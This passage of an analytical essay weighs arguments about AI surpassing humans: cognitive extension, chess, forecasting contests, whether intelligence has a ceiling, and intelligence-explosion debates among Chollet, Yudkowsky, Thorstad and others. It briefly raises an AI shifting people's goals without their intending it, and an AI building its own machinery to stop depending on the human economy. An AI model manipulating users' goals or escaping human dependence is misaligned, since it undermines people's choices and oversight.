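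Neither review tests premise 5 directly. The 2024 review included only tasks that people and AI could each attempt alone, and the 2026 analysis required a score for people working alone. If Smith's cloud laws exist, they would involve tasks that people could not do at all without AI. The experiments also provide little evidence about people who work with an AI for years.

### Chess with computers

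Chess players have had nearly thirty years to learn whether AI can extend human thinking. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997. The next year, he beat Veselin Topalov 4–0 without computers. A month later, they played a match in León, Spain, in which both could consult a computer during the game, and it ended 3–3. Kasparov said that the machines had canceled his advantage in calculating tactics, which left the players to compete on strategy.

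In 2005 an online chess tournament allowed any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs with three computers won it, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. The amateurs were much weaker players but better at using their programs. Many people took this as evidence that a person and a machine together would remain stronger than a machine alone.

Since then, the programs have improved far more than the people. The best programs now have Elo ratings roughly 800 points above the best human's, although the ratings come from separate competitions and are only loosely comparable. A player rated 800 points lower can expect to score about one point in a hundred games, so a grandmaster who overrules a top program is usually making a mistake.

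Players in top-level correspondence chess have days to think about each move and may use chess programs, and almost every game is now a draw. This suggests that people have very little left to add to the programs' play. It may also mean that good play by both sides always leads to a draw, in which case a stronger program would have little to add either.

Not Boring's *Evolving Minds* points out that people have become much better at chess and Go since computers first beat the best players. Players study with programs and remember some of what they learn, which is internalization in Hernández-Orallo and Vold's sense. But the programs improved faster, so people now contribute less to a team that includes a program, even though they know more about chess than ever.

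Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can practice by playing itself millions of times. Most research lacks these features, and people may contribute for longer by deciding what is worth finding out. Research most resembles chess where success can be tested automatically, such as in writing a proof that Lean will accept.

### How much can pass between a person and an AI

Even in an ideal partnership, the human has to take in the AI's results. *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) estimates that a person can now take in about 1,800 tokens (some 1,350 words) in one reading session, while the context windows of leading AI models hold one to two million tokens. The human figure is an extrapolation. It also depends on how long people choose to read at a stretch, so it may reflect their habits more than their abilities, since people do finish long books over several sessions.

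Reading speed is a firmer limit. At 240 words a minute, a person needs about 52 hours to read a million tokens. People who need only the conclusions may have very little to read, but even a short result can take a long time to understand, as Terence Tao found with the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture.

A cloud law would be far worse. If its shortest statement were a billion numbers long, a person reading one number per second without stopping would need about 32 years to finish, and would probably understand nothing at the end. The patterns that would give AI the greatest advantage are therefore the hardest for it to convey to people.

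AI could help with this too, by finding simpler descriptions that people can learn, as engineers did for the quadcopter, though only where such descriptions exist. This is probably the best hope for those who reject premise 5, because the AI would be closing the gap it had opened.

People can also reach correct verdicts on questions they can't fully follow. In experiments that Margondai and colleagues mention, two AI models argued opposite sides of a question in front of a weaker judge who lacked some of their information. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 60 to 88 percent, though the benefit shrank or disappeared in other settings. It can give the judge a better reason to accept a correct answer, but the judge may still be unable to explain why the answer is true.

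*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) treats this difference as central to science. If AI can verify findings faster than people can understand them, a verified finding is only potential progress until someone can explain it, criticize it and build on it. Suppose that AI produces 2,500 findings in a field this year and doubles its output annually, while the field's scientists can understand 250 a year. They will understand 10 percent of the findings after one year but only about 4 percent of the total after three, even though their knowledge grows every year.

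The paper proposes that scientists who report an AI's finding should state whether any human can explain why it holds. They could then concentrate on understanding the findings that would do the most harm if wrong. They could also postpone understanding under this proposal when a faster result would save many lives, as long as they say so openly.

### Reasoning with help, directing and accepting

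People who think with AI can be in one of three positions. Some reason with its help. They follow the argument, can say where they disagree, and could explain the result to someone else. Kasparov was in this position in León. Others direct the AI. They choose the questions and the system and test the results, but don't follow how the system reaches them, like biologists who check AlphaFold's predictions in the laboratory. The rest simply accept the answer because the AI has usually been right before.

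Only reasoning with help would refute premise 5, and only on tasks where AI would otherwise be ahead of people with older tools. It would also have to be fast enough to be practical. A mathematician who needs ten years to understand what an AI found in an afternoon can eventually think what the AI thought, but is still far slower.

People who direct an AI could achieve what it can, which is enough for many purposes. But they would be using thoughts that they could not have themselves, so the cognitive gap would remain. They would also need to be able to tell good results from bad ones. A laboratory can test a protein structure in weeks or months, but nobody can quickly test advice about how an economy will develop over thirty years. Oliveira (2025), in *Repensando as interações humano-IA por meio da mantenabilidade*, adds that an AI that understands human psychology may change people's goals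 without their intending it. People whose goals had changed in this way might still give the AI instructions without really choosing what it works towards.

A person who accepts the AI's answer on trust concedes that AI can think what humans with tools cannot. The person has added nothing to the answer and would have accepted a wrong one just as readily.

Mathematicians have already reasoned with help about some of the proofs that AI found in autumn 2026, including some they could not read until an AI rewrote them. Premise 5 is probably false, or true only of speed, for results like these, which have an explanation that people can follow. It is much more plausible for patterns that have no short description and cannot feasibly be divided into steps. Premise 3 concerns whether such patterns are common, so anyone who doubts it has good reason to doubt premise 5.

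## Whether intelligence has one scale and a ceiling

Premise 6 of the argument is that much remains to be gained above the human level. Some critics answer that "above" has no clear meaning here, because minds differ in too many ways for anyone to rank them. Others accept some kind of ranking but think people are already near the top. These objections conflict, since the second requires a scale and the first denies that there is one, and they need separate answers.

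### A ladder or a disk

The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, because each is good at different things. A squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, though people outdo squirrels at most other kinds of thinking. Kelly compares the idea of a single scale of intelligence to the old ladder of evolution, with simple creatures at the bottom and people at the top. He prefers a diagram that puts every living species on the rim of a disk, since all descend from equally long lines of survivors.

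Kelly expects engineers to create many new kinds of mind, each strong in some ways and weak in others. He thinks this would be more like the Cambrian explosion, when many new kinds of animal appeared, than like a nuclear explosion. He also argues that every design involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will do each task worse than a mind specialized for it. He notes that two hundred years after the industrial revolution, no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

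Trade-offs are a good reason to doubt that one mind could be the best possible at everything, but one mind could still be better than people at everything. A champion decathlete loses to specialists in nearly every event but beats almost everyone else in all ten. The comparison with physical machines is also weaker than it looks, because an AI can pass a calculation to a calculator and a chess position to a chess program.

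### The problem of weights

Chilson and Schwitzgebel make the objection more precise. Suppose somebody tests a system on every kind of mental task, weights each result by how important they think the task is, and combines the results into a single score. The score depends on the weights, and there is no neutral way to choose them. For example, system A might score 90 in mathematics and 40 in dealing with people, while system B scores 60 and 80. With equal weights, B wins by 70 to 65. If mathematics counts for 70 percent, A wins by 75 to 66.

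Chilson and Schwitzgebel define general intelligence as the ability to use information to reach many different goals in many different settings. This ability comes in degrees, but along so many dimensions that any single number would reflect arbitrary choices. Using people as the standard doesn't solve this, because human abilities are also an odd mix in which language comes easily but abstract logic doesn't. They add that blaming an AI for failing outside the conditions it was built for can be as unfair as a dolphin blaming people for how badly they manage in the sea.

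If intelligence has no single scale, a graph of it rising exponentially has no definite quantity on its vertical axis. The growth equations for an intelligence explosion would need a narrower quantity, such as the speed at which AI improves a given kind of software. Tests would also show less about an AI's general ability than they seem to. An AI that fails an easy-looking task may still be extremely capable, and a high IQ score doesn't show wide ability, because the link between IQ tests and other abilities comes from studying people.

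But the choice of weights matters only when each system is better than the other at something. If system C scores 95 in mathematics and 90 in dealing with people, it beats both A and B whatever the weights. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence describes such a case, since it requires a system to greatly exceed people in virtually all domains. So the objection is a serious problem for claims that one mind is twice as intelligent as another, but not for the idea of superintelligence.

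### A general factor in AI benchmarks

Whether AI systems tend to be good at everything at once is partly an empirical question. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed that a single general intelligence, *g*, explains this. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for the same pattern in AI, treating 39 language models from 2019 to 2025 as the test-takers and 14 benchmarks as the tests.

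His main measure is the first principal component, which is the weighted total of the test scores that captures as much as possible of the differences among the test takers. If there are k tests, and every pair has the same correlation r, this total captures a share of the differences equal to

(1 + (k − 1)r)/k

A single number summarizes performance on five tests well only if the tests are strongly correlated. If the correlation r between every pair of tests is 0.875, one number can capture 90 percent of the variation in scores, but if the tests are unrelated and r is 0, it can capture only 20 percent.

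Krakauer found a share of 90 percent for the 19 models with scores on five major benchmarks. Studies of people usually find 40 to 60 percent. On the eight benchmarks with enough data to compare, every pair was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.82. He then split the models by release date and looked at four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming.

| Release period | Models | Average correlation | Share captured by one number |
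|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer suggests that AI has begun to specialize. Models that reason at length before answering outperform others on hard mathematics and science tests, while a different ability, closer to breadth of recall, matters more on other tests.

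That would fit Chilson and Schwitzgebel's view, but the last row contains only four models. Unrelated scores from four models on four tests would produce a share of roughly 60 percent on average, so 64 percent is weak evidence. Some of these benchmarks had also become too easy. Once every model scores near 100, the remaining differences are mostly luck, and the correlations fall. Krakauer treats the result as provisional.

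There are also reasons to be cautious about the high figures for earlier models. Newer models were better at everything, just as older children are taller and know more words, although height doesn't improve vocabulary. AI companies also train their models on much of the same text and aim for high scores on the same benchmarks.

The data partly support David Chalmers's version of the explosion argument, which assumes that other abilities rise along with programming. In Krakauer's sample, models that were better at programming were usually better at mathematics and general knowledge. But people had designed those models to be good at all three. An AI that worked only on its own programming ability might not improve so evenly.

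### A decisive lead without a single scale

In *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, an online supplement to their book on superintelligence, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares agree that intelligence is not a single quantity and that gains in it may not always bring gains in power. But they note that animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, and people are still far ahead of chimpanzees. Human minds have many limitations, yet people reached the moon. They argue that a superintelligence could also have limitations and be as far ahead of people as people are of chimpanzees.

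This seems right, and Kelly's squirrel example supports it. Squirrels are better than people at remembering where acorns are, but people decide whether to cut down the forest. The side that leads in a few important abilities, such as planning, science and persuasion, can get its way even if the other side is better at something else.

The comparison shows that such a gap is possible, not that AI will create one, and much of the human lead over chimpanzees may come from culture. Still, we can ask whether AI will create such a gap or cause an intelligence explosion without ranking whole minds, because both questions concern particular abilities.

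### Chollet's optimality bound

Chollet also rejects the idea that intelligence can grow forever, but for a different reason. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he separates intelligence from skill, because a company can make a program highly skilled at a task by supplying enough training data. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience into skill at tasks it hasn't prepared for. In his 2026 posts, he called this efficiency a conversion ratio with an optimality bound, meaning a best possible rate. He compared improving it to making a ball rounder, where the gains shrink as the ball approaches a perfect sphere.

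A guessing game shows how such a bound works. One player picks a whole number from 1 to a million, and the other has to find it by asking yes-or-no questions. Asking "Is it 1?", "Is it 2?" and so on takes about half a million questions on average, while halving the range each time takes at most 20. No intelligence could guarantee success with ten questions, because ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 1,024 possibilities. A player who needs 22 questions is already close to perfect, so a superintelligence could improve on them by only two.

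If learning about the world is like this game, and people are at 22 questions, then premise 6 is doubtful. But the bound applies to drawing conclusions from limited information, and many hard problems aren't short of information. The rules of chess contain everything a player needs to find the best move, yet the best programs are rated hundreds of points above the best people. Mathematicians had all the relevant axioms for the problems that AI solved in 2026. The difficulty in these cases is working out what the information implies, and a maximum rate of learning from experience doesn't limit that.

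Chollet could reply that chess programs have skill and not intelligence. That fits his definition, but it makes the ceiling on intelligence less important, because a machine could stay below it and still be more skilled than people in virtually all domains. That would make it a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

Towell objects, based on the no-free-lunch theorem, that a learner can be near the optimum only for some class of problems. For example, a learner might see the digits 1, 0, 1, 0 and have to predict the next one. Among all possible sequences, as many continue with 0 as with 1, so every prediction method is right half the time on average. A method does better only if the sequences it is used on tend to have the patterns it is suited to. Towell thinks human brains are suited to the patterns that mattered to our ancestors, such as the relationships among a few people or the steps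 in making a tool. Brains would then be close to the best learners for problems with few variables and much further from the best for problems with hundreds.

The theorem alone doesn't establish that. The real world is much more orderly than a list of all possible sequences, and a learner that expects simple patterns can do well in many settings. People have used brains that evolved for small groups and stone tools to discover quantum mechanics. But Towell is right that Chollet needs evidence about each kind of problem, and that success at learning from a few examples isn't enough evidence about the other kinds.

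Small improvements near a ceiling can also make a large difference on long tasks. If a task has 1,000 steps and any mistake means failure, a worker who gets 99 percent of steps right succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts, while one who gets 99.9 percent right succeeds more than a third of the time.

Kelly argues more generally that intelligence should have a ceiling because temperature, speed and everything else in physics seem to be finite, and he asks why people couldn't already be at the maximum. They could be, but the existence of a limit is no evidence of where it is. Nothing can travel faster than light, for example, but light is more than 20 million times faster than the fastest sprinter.

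### Irreducible error

In 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that many important areas have a high irreducible error, the error that remains in a prediction however intelligent the predictor, because the outcome is partly random or the data are missing. They also think that trained people are already close to the limit this error sets, and that few real tasks are like chess, where computers far outperform people.

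Suppose an event has a 70 percent chance of happening, and nobody could possibly know more than that. A common way to score a forecast is to take the difference between the probability the forecaster gave and the result (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't) and square it. Lower scores are better. If the true chance is p and the forecaster says q, the average score is

p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

The first part is the irreducible error, which is 0.21 here, and the second is the forecaster's own mistake. Someone who says 60 percent adds only 0.01, for a total of 0.22, so even a perfect forecaster could barely beat them. It would take more than 300 such questions to clearly distinguish the perfect forecaster's lead from luck.

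But how much error is irreducible depends on the data the forecaster has. The chance of rain tomorrow might be 70 percent for someone looking at the sky and 95 percent for someone with a radar image. An AI that found and read more relevant information would have less irreducible error than people who hadn't. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is strongest where the missing data don't exist anywhere, as when forecasting a decision that a president will make next month but hasn't yet thought about.

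### How chaos limits prediction

Better data help surprisingly little in predicting a chaotic system, in which tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a temperature forecast doubles every day, and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches 6.4 degrees. If the first measurements are off by 0.1 degrees, the forecast is useful for six days, because 0.1 × 2⁶ = 6.4.

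Suppose somebody builds instruments a thousand times more accurate. Since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, the error takes about ten days to grow back to 0.1 degrees, and the forecast lasts about 16 days instead of six. Another thousandfold improvement adds another ten days. Adding a hundred days would require instruments about 10³⁰ times more accurate than the originals. Intelligence doesn't change this arithmetic, though it may help someone design the instruments.

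Sotala writes that weather forecasters have few observations compared with the number of ways the weather can vary, and that small errors grow until the forecast is worthless. Sotala adds that errors come from imperfect models and limited computing time. A better thinker could reduce these other errors, so people may have more room to improve than the doubling alone suggests.

Chaos also limits control much less than it limits prediction. A cyclist can't foresee every wobble in the next minute, but stays upright by correcting each one as it begins. If an error in a system doubles every day, measuring and correcting the system daily can keep the error small. An AI that reacted a thousand times faster than people do could therefore control some systems that neither could predict far ahead.

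### People and machines at forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor's position led them to predict that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people worked in teams and had simple automated tools. Because those teams are humans with tools, testing the prediction would help show whether there is a gap between AI and extended humans, as well as whether there is a ceiling.

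The forecasting website Metaculus has compared AI with a team of professional forecasters since 2024. Its *FutureEval spring results* describes the spring 2026 round, in which ten professionals gave probabilities on 99 questions about politics, economics, technology and other subjects. They had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. Metaculus hid these forecasts from the AI systems, or bots. It formed the bot team from the ten bots that did best on other questions, so that luck on these 99 couldn't get a bot onto the team.

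When an event happens, the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probability to the professionals' probability. A score of 0 is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The summer figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

| Round | Bots' average score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
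| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

In the second quarter of 2025, when the professionals gave a 60 percent chance to something that then happened, the bot team would typically have given it about 49 percent. By summer 2026, the bot team would have given it 59.8 percent. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot that summer, down from nine in the spring.

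AI did better in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places, the first win for an AI. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that the AI company Preseen had come third in the spring Cup. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. People still held second and third place on August 20, a few weeks before the final result, so the exact order probably depended partly on luck.

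### What the tie can show

A statistical tie doesn't prove that the two sides are equally good. Wilson reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer, which means that two equally good teams would differ by at least this much about 93 percent of the time. Together with the 0.26-point lead, that figure implies a margin of error of about six points. The results are therefore consistent with either the professionals or the bots being about six points better, but not with the 20-point lead the professionals had a year earlier.

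We would expect this tie if people and AI had both reached the limit of what anyone can predict, but also if AI were passing the human level on its way up. The bots went from 20 points behind to roughly level in about a year, and there have been only two rounds since. If they stay level for several years while AI keeps improving at other things, that will be good evidence of a ceiling. *Stižu superprognostičari* (2026), in the Croatian newspaper Jutarnji list, identified the key question as whether some limits to prediction hold for people and AI alike.

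Results from the spring suggested that the bots themselves had room to improve. Metaculus ran eight pairs of bots that differed only in how much the model reasoned, and the bot that reasoned more won in every pair. A team of the two best bots also did better than the best bot alone, so that bot must have been missing something. But these results show room for improvement below or around the level of the best people, and the dispute is about how much there is above that level.

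Machines might also match people by copying them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records. One system ranked above them on questions from prediction markets, where traders bet on what will happen. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it could see. The superforecasters' results also date from 2024, and the forecasters worked largely alone, although teams do better. Good Judgment has a financial interest in the answer because it sells forecasts by superforecasters, but the institute acknowledges that its human baseline is old.

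*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post, reports a simpler test. ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price, so anyone can match the market by repeating it. By August 2026 the benchmark had tested 527 forecasters, and none had clearly beaten the price. The top AI system and the superforecasters came closest. This is some evidence for a limit that people and machines share. But a market price combines the knowledge of many traders, some of whom now use AI, and failing to beat it doesn't show that nobody could.

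The best evidence that AI can exceed expert forecasters comes from finance. In the Fortune article *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street*, Roberts (2026) compared estimates of company earnings by the startup Samaya with Wall Street's. Samaya's were closer 40 times out of 50. If both were equally good, the chance of Samaya doing so 40 or more times would be about 1 in 84,000. Wall Street's analysts have colleagues, data and software, so they count as extended humans. However, companies often report slightly more than analysts expect, so a program that raised each Wall Street estimate a little might also win often. The number of wins also doesn't measure how much closer Samaya's estimates were.

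In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting one founder whose AI had reportedly turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months, and another who reported beating the stock market by 25 percent. Alexander believes them. Profits like these would be hard to explain if traders had already reached the limit of prediction. But a few successful startups are a poor sample, because founders whose AI lost money have less reason to talk about it.

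Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has therefore held so far in the area they named, but AI was clearly behind the professionals until this year, so there has been little time for the prediction to fail. Most of the questions in these contests resolve within months, and many aren't about geopolitics. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, thinks AI already equals or beats the best people on ordinary questions. The next task is to find out how well it does on others, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Such questions matter more to anyone making a decision, but the answers are harder to judge.

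### Expertise and feedback

Sotala approaches the question of a ceiling by asking what makes people experts and how an AI might improve on it. On this account, expertise consists mainly of good mental representations, which let an expert recognize a situation and know what to expect. A novice has to reason through the options and often chooses badly anyway. In one of Sotala's examples, a fire lieutenant ordered his crew out of a house because something felt wrong, and the floor then collapsed into a burning basement he hadn't known about. The fire had looked like an ordinary kitchen fire, but it was too hot and too quiet for one, and water had too little effect on it.

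People build these representations through practice with feedback, and some professions get very little feedback. In a list that Sotala reproduces, the psychologist James Shanteau classes weather forecasters, chess masters, physicists and accountants as experts who perform well, and court judges, parole officers, intelligence analysts and stockbrokers as experts who perform badly. A weather forecaster makes the same kind of prediction every day and soon learns whether it was right, while an intelligence analyst may never find out.

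Experts may predict poorly because the subject is too random for anyone to predict, or because they never had the feedback they needed to learn it. Only the first, irreducible error, sets a limit for AI. A parole officer who decides 20 cases a week for 30 years sees about 30,000 cases, and may not hear how most of them turned out. An AI could study millions of cases along with their outcomes. It would still lack some feedback, since no record can show what a prisoner who was denied parole would have done if released.

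Sotala looks at whether AI could improve on people in two parts of expertise, recognizing patterns and simulating what will happen, and concludes that AI could substantially exceed human intelligence even though prediction has real limits. The conclusion is more convincing for fields with fast, clear feedback, where an AI can practice far more than any person, than for fields where outcomes take decades. Much of AI research has fast, clear feedback, since a researcher who changes a training method can often test it on a small model within days.

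## Whether greater intelligence would produce an explosion

An AI might find patterns that no team of people could find with older tools, and still be no better than people at improving AI. Cognitive extension gives skeptics a reason to expect this. If human intelligence lies largely in tools and institutions, then civilization has been improving its own intelligence for thousands of years without an intelligence explosion, and an AI would be one more contributor to a slow process.

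In 2017, Chollet described human brains as modules in a much larger system of books, computers, mathematics and science. He wrote that no individual could build a superhuman AI, though civilization as a whole might. He inferred that the resulting AIs, like individual people, could not develop an AI greater than themselves. Yudkowsky answered him passage by passage in MIRI's reply.

In *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), a reply to David Chalmers, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen made the related argument that a program can't become ever more intelligent by rewriting itself in isolation, because thinking depends on a body, surroundings and other people. Magnus Vinding's *Reflections on Intelligence* (2016) distinguishes what a brain can do from the ability to achieve goals, which depends on a huge stock of tools and specialists. Making a computer chip, for example, takes mines,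 chemical plants and lens makers as well as good designers. To improve its own hardware, an AI would have to replace much of the economy or work with it.

These arguments concern where intelligence is located, which doesn't settle how fast it can grow. Heylighen himself expected rapid growth, in a "global brain" of people and computers connected by the internet. If AI came to do most of the work in such a system, there could still be an intelligence explosion.

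### Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet

Yudkowsky thinks Chollet's inference relies on a false rule that no single system can get much further on a problem than civilization already has. In 2017, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules of Go, played against itself for three days, and surpassed everyone who had studied the game over more than two thousand years. Yudkowsky asks why designing AI should be different.

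AlphaGo Zero is a counterexample to the general rule, but designing AI may not be enough like Go for the same thing to happen there. In its three days of training, AlphaGo Zero played about 4.9 million games against itself, and each was an experiment that took very little computing and had a clear result. Testing an idea about how to train a large AI can take weeks and thousands of chips.

Yudkowsky also doubts that a civilization's brainpower is the sum of its members' brainpower. Garry Kasparov once played a single game of chess against thousands of people, who coordinated on an online forum with help from four strong players, and he won. Yudkowsky infers that brains combine poorly because people can convey so little to one another in words, so an AI wouldn't need a thousand brains' worth of computing to beat a thousand people. But the game probably understates what a well-organized group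 can do, because Kasparov's opponents all worked on the same move, whereas researchers can divide a project among specialists.

Chollet also argues that people with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world or solve all its major problems. Yudkowsky replies that all human brains have nearly the same design. If a new mental ability required ten genes, and half the population carried each one, only one person in 1,024 would have all ten. That is too few for natural selection to favor the genes strongly. Even geniuses therefore differ from other people in fairly small ways, and we can learn little from their careers about a mind a hundred times larger or a million times faster.

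Chollet denied that any intelligence is general, citing the no-free-lunch theorem. Yudkowsky answers with a rule for predicting coin flips that dates from the eighteenth century. After M heads and N tails, it gives the next flip a chance of heads equal to

(M + 1)/(M + N + 2)

After four heads and no tails, for example, Laplace's rule of succession gives the chance of heads as 5/6. A program that always predicts 73 percent does slightly better than the rule if the coin really lands heads 73 percent of the time, but very badly if the true figure is 7 percent. The rule's estimate gets close to either figure within a few hundred flips. But if the sequence is heads, tails, tails, repeated forever, the rule settles on one-third, while a person soon predicts every flip. Some methods therefore work in many more situations than others. This is a good reply to the claim that general intelligence is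 impossible, though it doesn't show how much more general than people a machine could be.

Yudkowsky deals with several other points more briefly.

| Chollet's argument | Yudkowsky's reply |
|---|---|
| Children who grow up without human culture don't develop human intelligence | Evolution could count on other people being there, so it had no reason to build brains that manage without them |
| A human brain might not learn to control an octopus's body | People learn to fly airplanes, and a few days of practice would hardly delay an AI |
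| A brain with smarter parts has more trouble coordinating them | The same argument would show that people can't be much smarter than chimpanzees |
| Very high IQ may bring a greater risk of mental illness | Biological systems often break down outside their usual range, wherever the ultimate limit is |

Chollet's essay also lists systems that already improve themselves, such as robots that make better robots and investors who reinvest their profits. He claims that bottlenecks and counter-reactions keep all such systems from growing exponentially. Yudkowsky points out that the world economy has grown exponentially for a long time. This refutes Chollet's claim, but an economy that grows by 3 percent a year takes about 23 years to double, which is too slow to resemble an explosion. Yudkowsky's case therefore depends on AI's feedback being much faster.

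The two agree more about science. Chollet thought physics had advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the half century before, and Yudkowsky broadly accepts that recent progress has been linear. Yudkowsky blames bureaucracy and the fact that every newborn has to learn everything from the beginning. Programmers can copy an AI's knowledge, so if he is right, research done by AI could escape the slowdown. But if science slowed because researchers had already made the easy discoveries, AI would face the same difficulty.

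Yudkowsky says he is only testing Chollet's arguments, not making the whole case for an explosion. His replies succeed against the claim that an explosion is impossible, but whether one is likely depends on how quickly research gets harder.

### Harder ideas and bottlenecks

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad criticizes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He argues that the claim's leading defenders, including Chalmers and Bostrom, assume growth rates they haven't adequately supported.

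One of his main objections is that good ideas get harder to find. The standard example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that keeping up this pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If AI research is similar, each generation of AI will face a harder problem than the one before and may need all its extra ability just to keep progress steady.

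The same example can support the case for an explosion. Over the 43 years that Bloom and colleagues studied, doubling every two years would multiply the number of transistors by about three million, while the research effort behind each doubling rose only 18-fold. If chips had designed their successors, and a chip with twice as many transistors could do twice as much research, the supply of research would have grown far faster than the difficulty. In reality people designed the chips, and the number of researchers grew slowly. Rising difficulty therefore doesn't rule out an explosion, but AI's research ability would have to grow faster than the difficulty does.

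Thorstad's other main objection is that growth is limited by whatever is essential and hard to improve. Suppose a new AI model takes six months of thinking and programming and six months of training and testing. An AI that did the first part instantly would only double the pace of development.

In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky argues that intelligent agents look for ways around bottlenecks, which is why the world economy didn't stop growing when it ran short of one crop or another. He suggests that an AI that could design proteins to order might build its own molecular machinery and no longer need most of the human economy. But such an AI would already be extremely capable, and the example doesn't explain how AI would get past earlier bottlenecks, while it still depended on ordinary chip factories and power stations.

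### The growth of AI labor

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI labor is growing fast enough to overcome these difficulties. They estimate that human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5 percent a year. Each year, companies increase the computing power used to train leading AI models about 4.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given performance to about a third. Improvements made after the main training, such as teaching models to use tools, have roughly the same effect as another threefold increase. Together, these gains are equivalent to increasing training compute more than 30-fold a year.

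The total work AI can do also depends on how many copies companies can run. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI's cognitive labor is growing more than 20-fold a year, over 500 times faster than human cognitive labor.

Growth this fast can go unnoticed for a while. Suppose AI does one unit of research for every thousand that people do, and AI's output grows 20-fold a year while people's grows by 5 percent.

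| Year | AI research | Human research | Growth in the total over the past year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | |
| 1 | 20 | 1,050 | 7% |
| 2 | 400 | 1,103 | 40% |
| 3 | 8,000 | 1,158 | 510% |

MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that AI would probably bring about a century of technological progress in under a decade. The growing difficulty of finding new ideas would not by itself prevent this. If researchers don't duplicate one another's work, ten times the current research effort would at first make progress ten times faster. To keep up that pace as ideas got harder to find, research effort would have to grow as much each year as it now does in ten, or by about 63 percent at most. Twenty-fold growth a year is far more than this requires.

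According to an online announcement, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts very rapid progress even if AI does not speed up its own improvement, companies soon stop increasing computing power, and algorithms improve more slowly. Its main conclusion therefore depends on having enough AI systems that can replace human researchers, not on an intelligence explosion.

The weakest step in the argument is from computing power to research, because the figures measure computing power adjusted for efficiency, and 20 times as much computing power may not produce 20 times as much useful research. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect less acceleration where experiments are slow or expensive, as in particle physics and drug development, than in mathematics or computer science. AI research belongs partly to both groups, since it is work on software but needs expensive experiments.

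### A theorem about machines that design machines

All these growth arguments assume that an AI can design a more intelligent AI. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (Samuel Alexander, 2019) gives a mathematical reason to doubt this. It measures intelligence with ordinals, which extend the counting numbers beyond the finite. The first infinite ordinal, ω, comes after 0, 1, 2 and all the other finite numbers, and is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and many more.

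Computer programs can stand for ordinals. A program that does nothing stands for 0. A program that prints that program stands for 1, and a program that prints the program for 1 stands for 2. A program that keeps printing all of these forever stands for ω. In general, a program that prints only programs of this kind stands for the smallest ordinal larger than all of theirs. Alexander imagines giving a machine eternity to list every program it knows to stand for an ordinal. Its intelligence is the smallest ordinal larger than all those on its list.

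Suppose that machine A designs machine B, knows B's code, and knows that B never believes a mathematical falsehood. A can write a program that runs B and prints everything on B's list. Since B makes no mistakes, A knows that this program stands for an ordinal. That ordinal is larger than any on B's list, so A counts as more intelligent than B.

Part of the result survives even if we reject this measure of intelligence. Every countdown through the ordinals ends. A countdown from ω, for example, must first step to a finite number, such as a million, which leaves at most a million more steps. So there can't be an endless series of machines in which each knows the next machine's code and knows that the next machine is never wrong.

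The proof is sound, but its assumptions fit real AI badly. Companies have their models' code, but they don't know that the models hold no false mathematical beliefs, and can usually rely only on tests. The theorem doesn't cover a designer that merely has good evidence that its successor is reliable. The measure also ignores speed. A slow machine could rank above one that does a century of research in a day, because both have unlimited time to make their lists. Alexander also points out an exception. If two machines each write half of a third machine's code and keep their halves secret, neither knows the whole code, so the third could be more intelligent than both. He concludes that an explosion is "not a foregone conclusion", which is much weaker than saying it can't happen.

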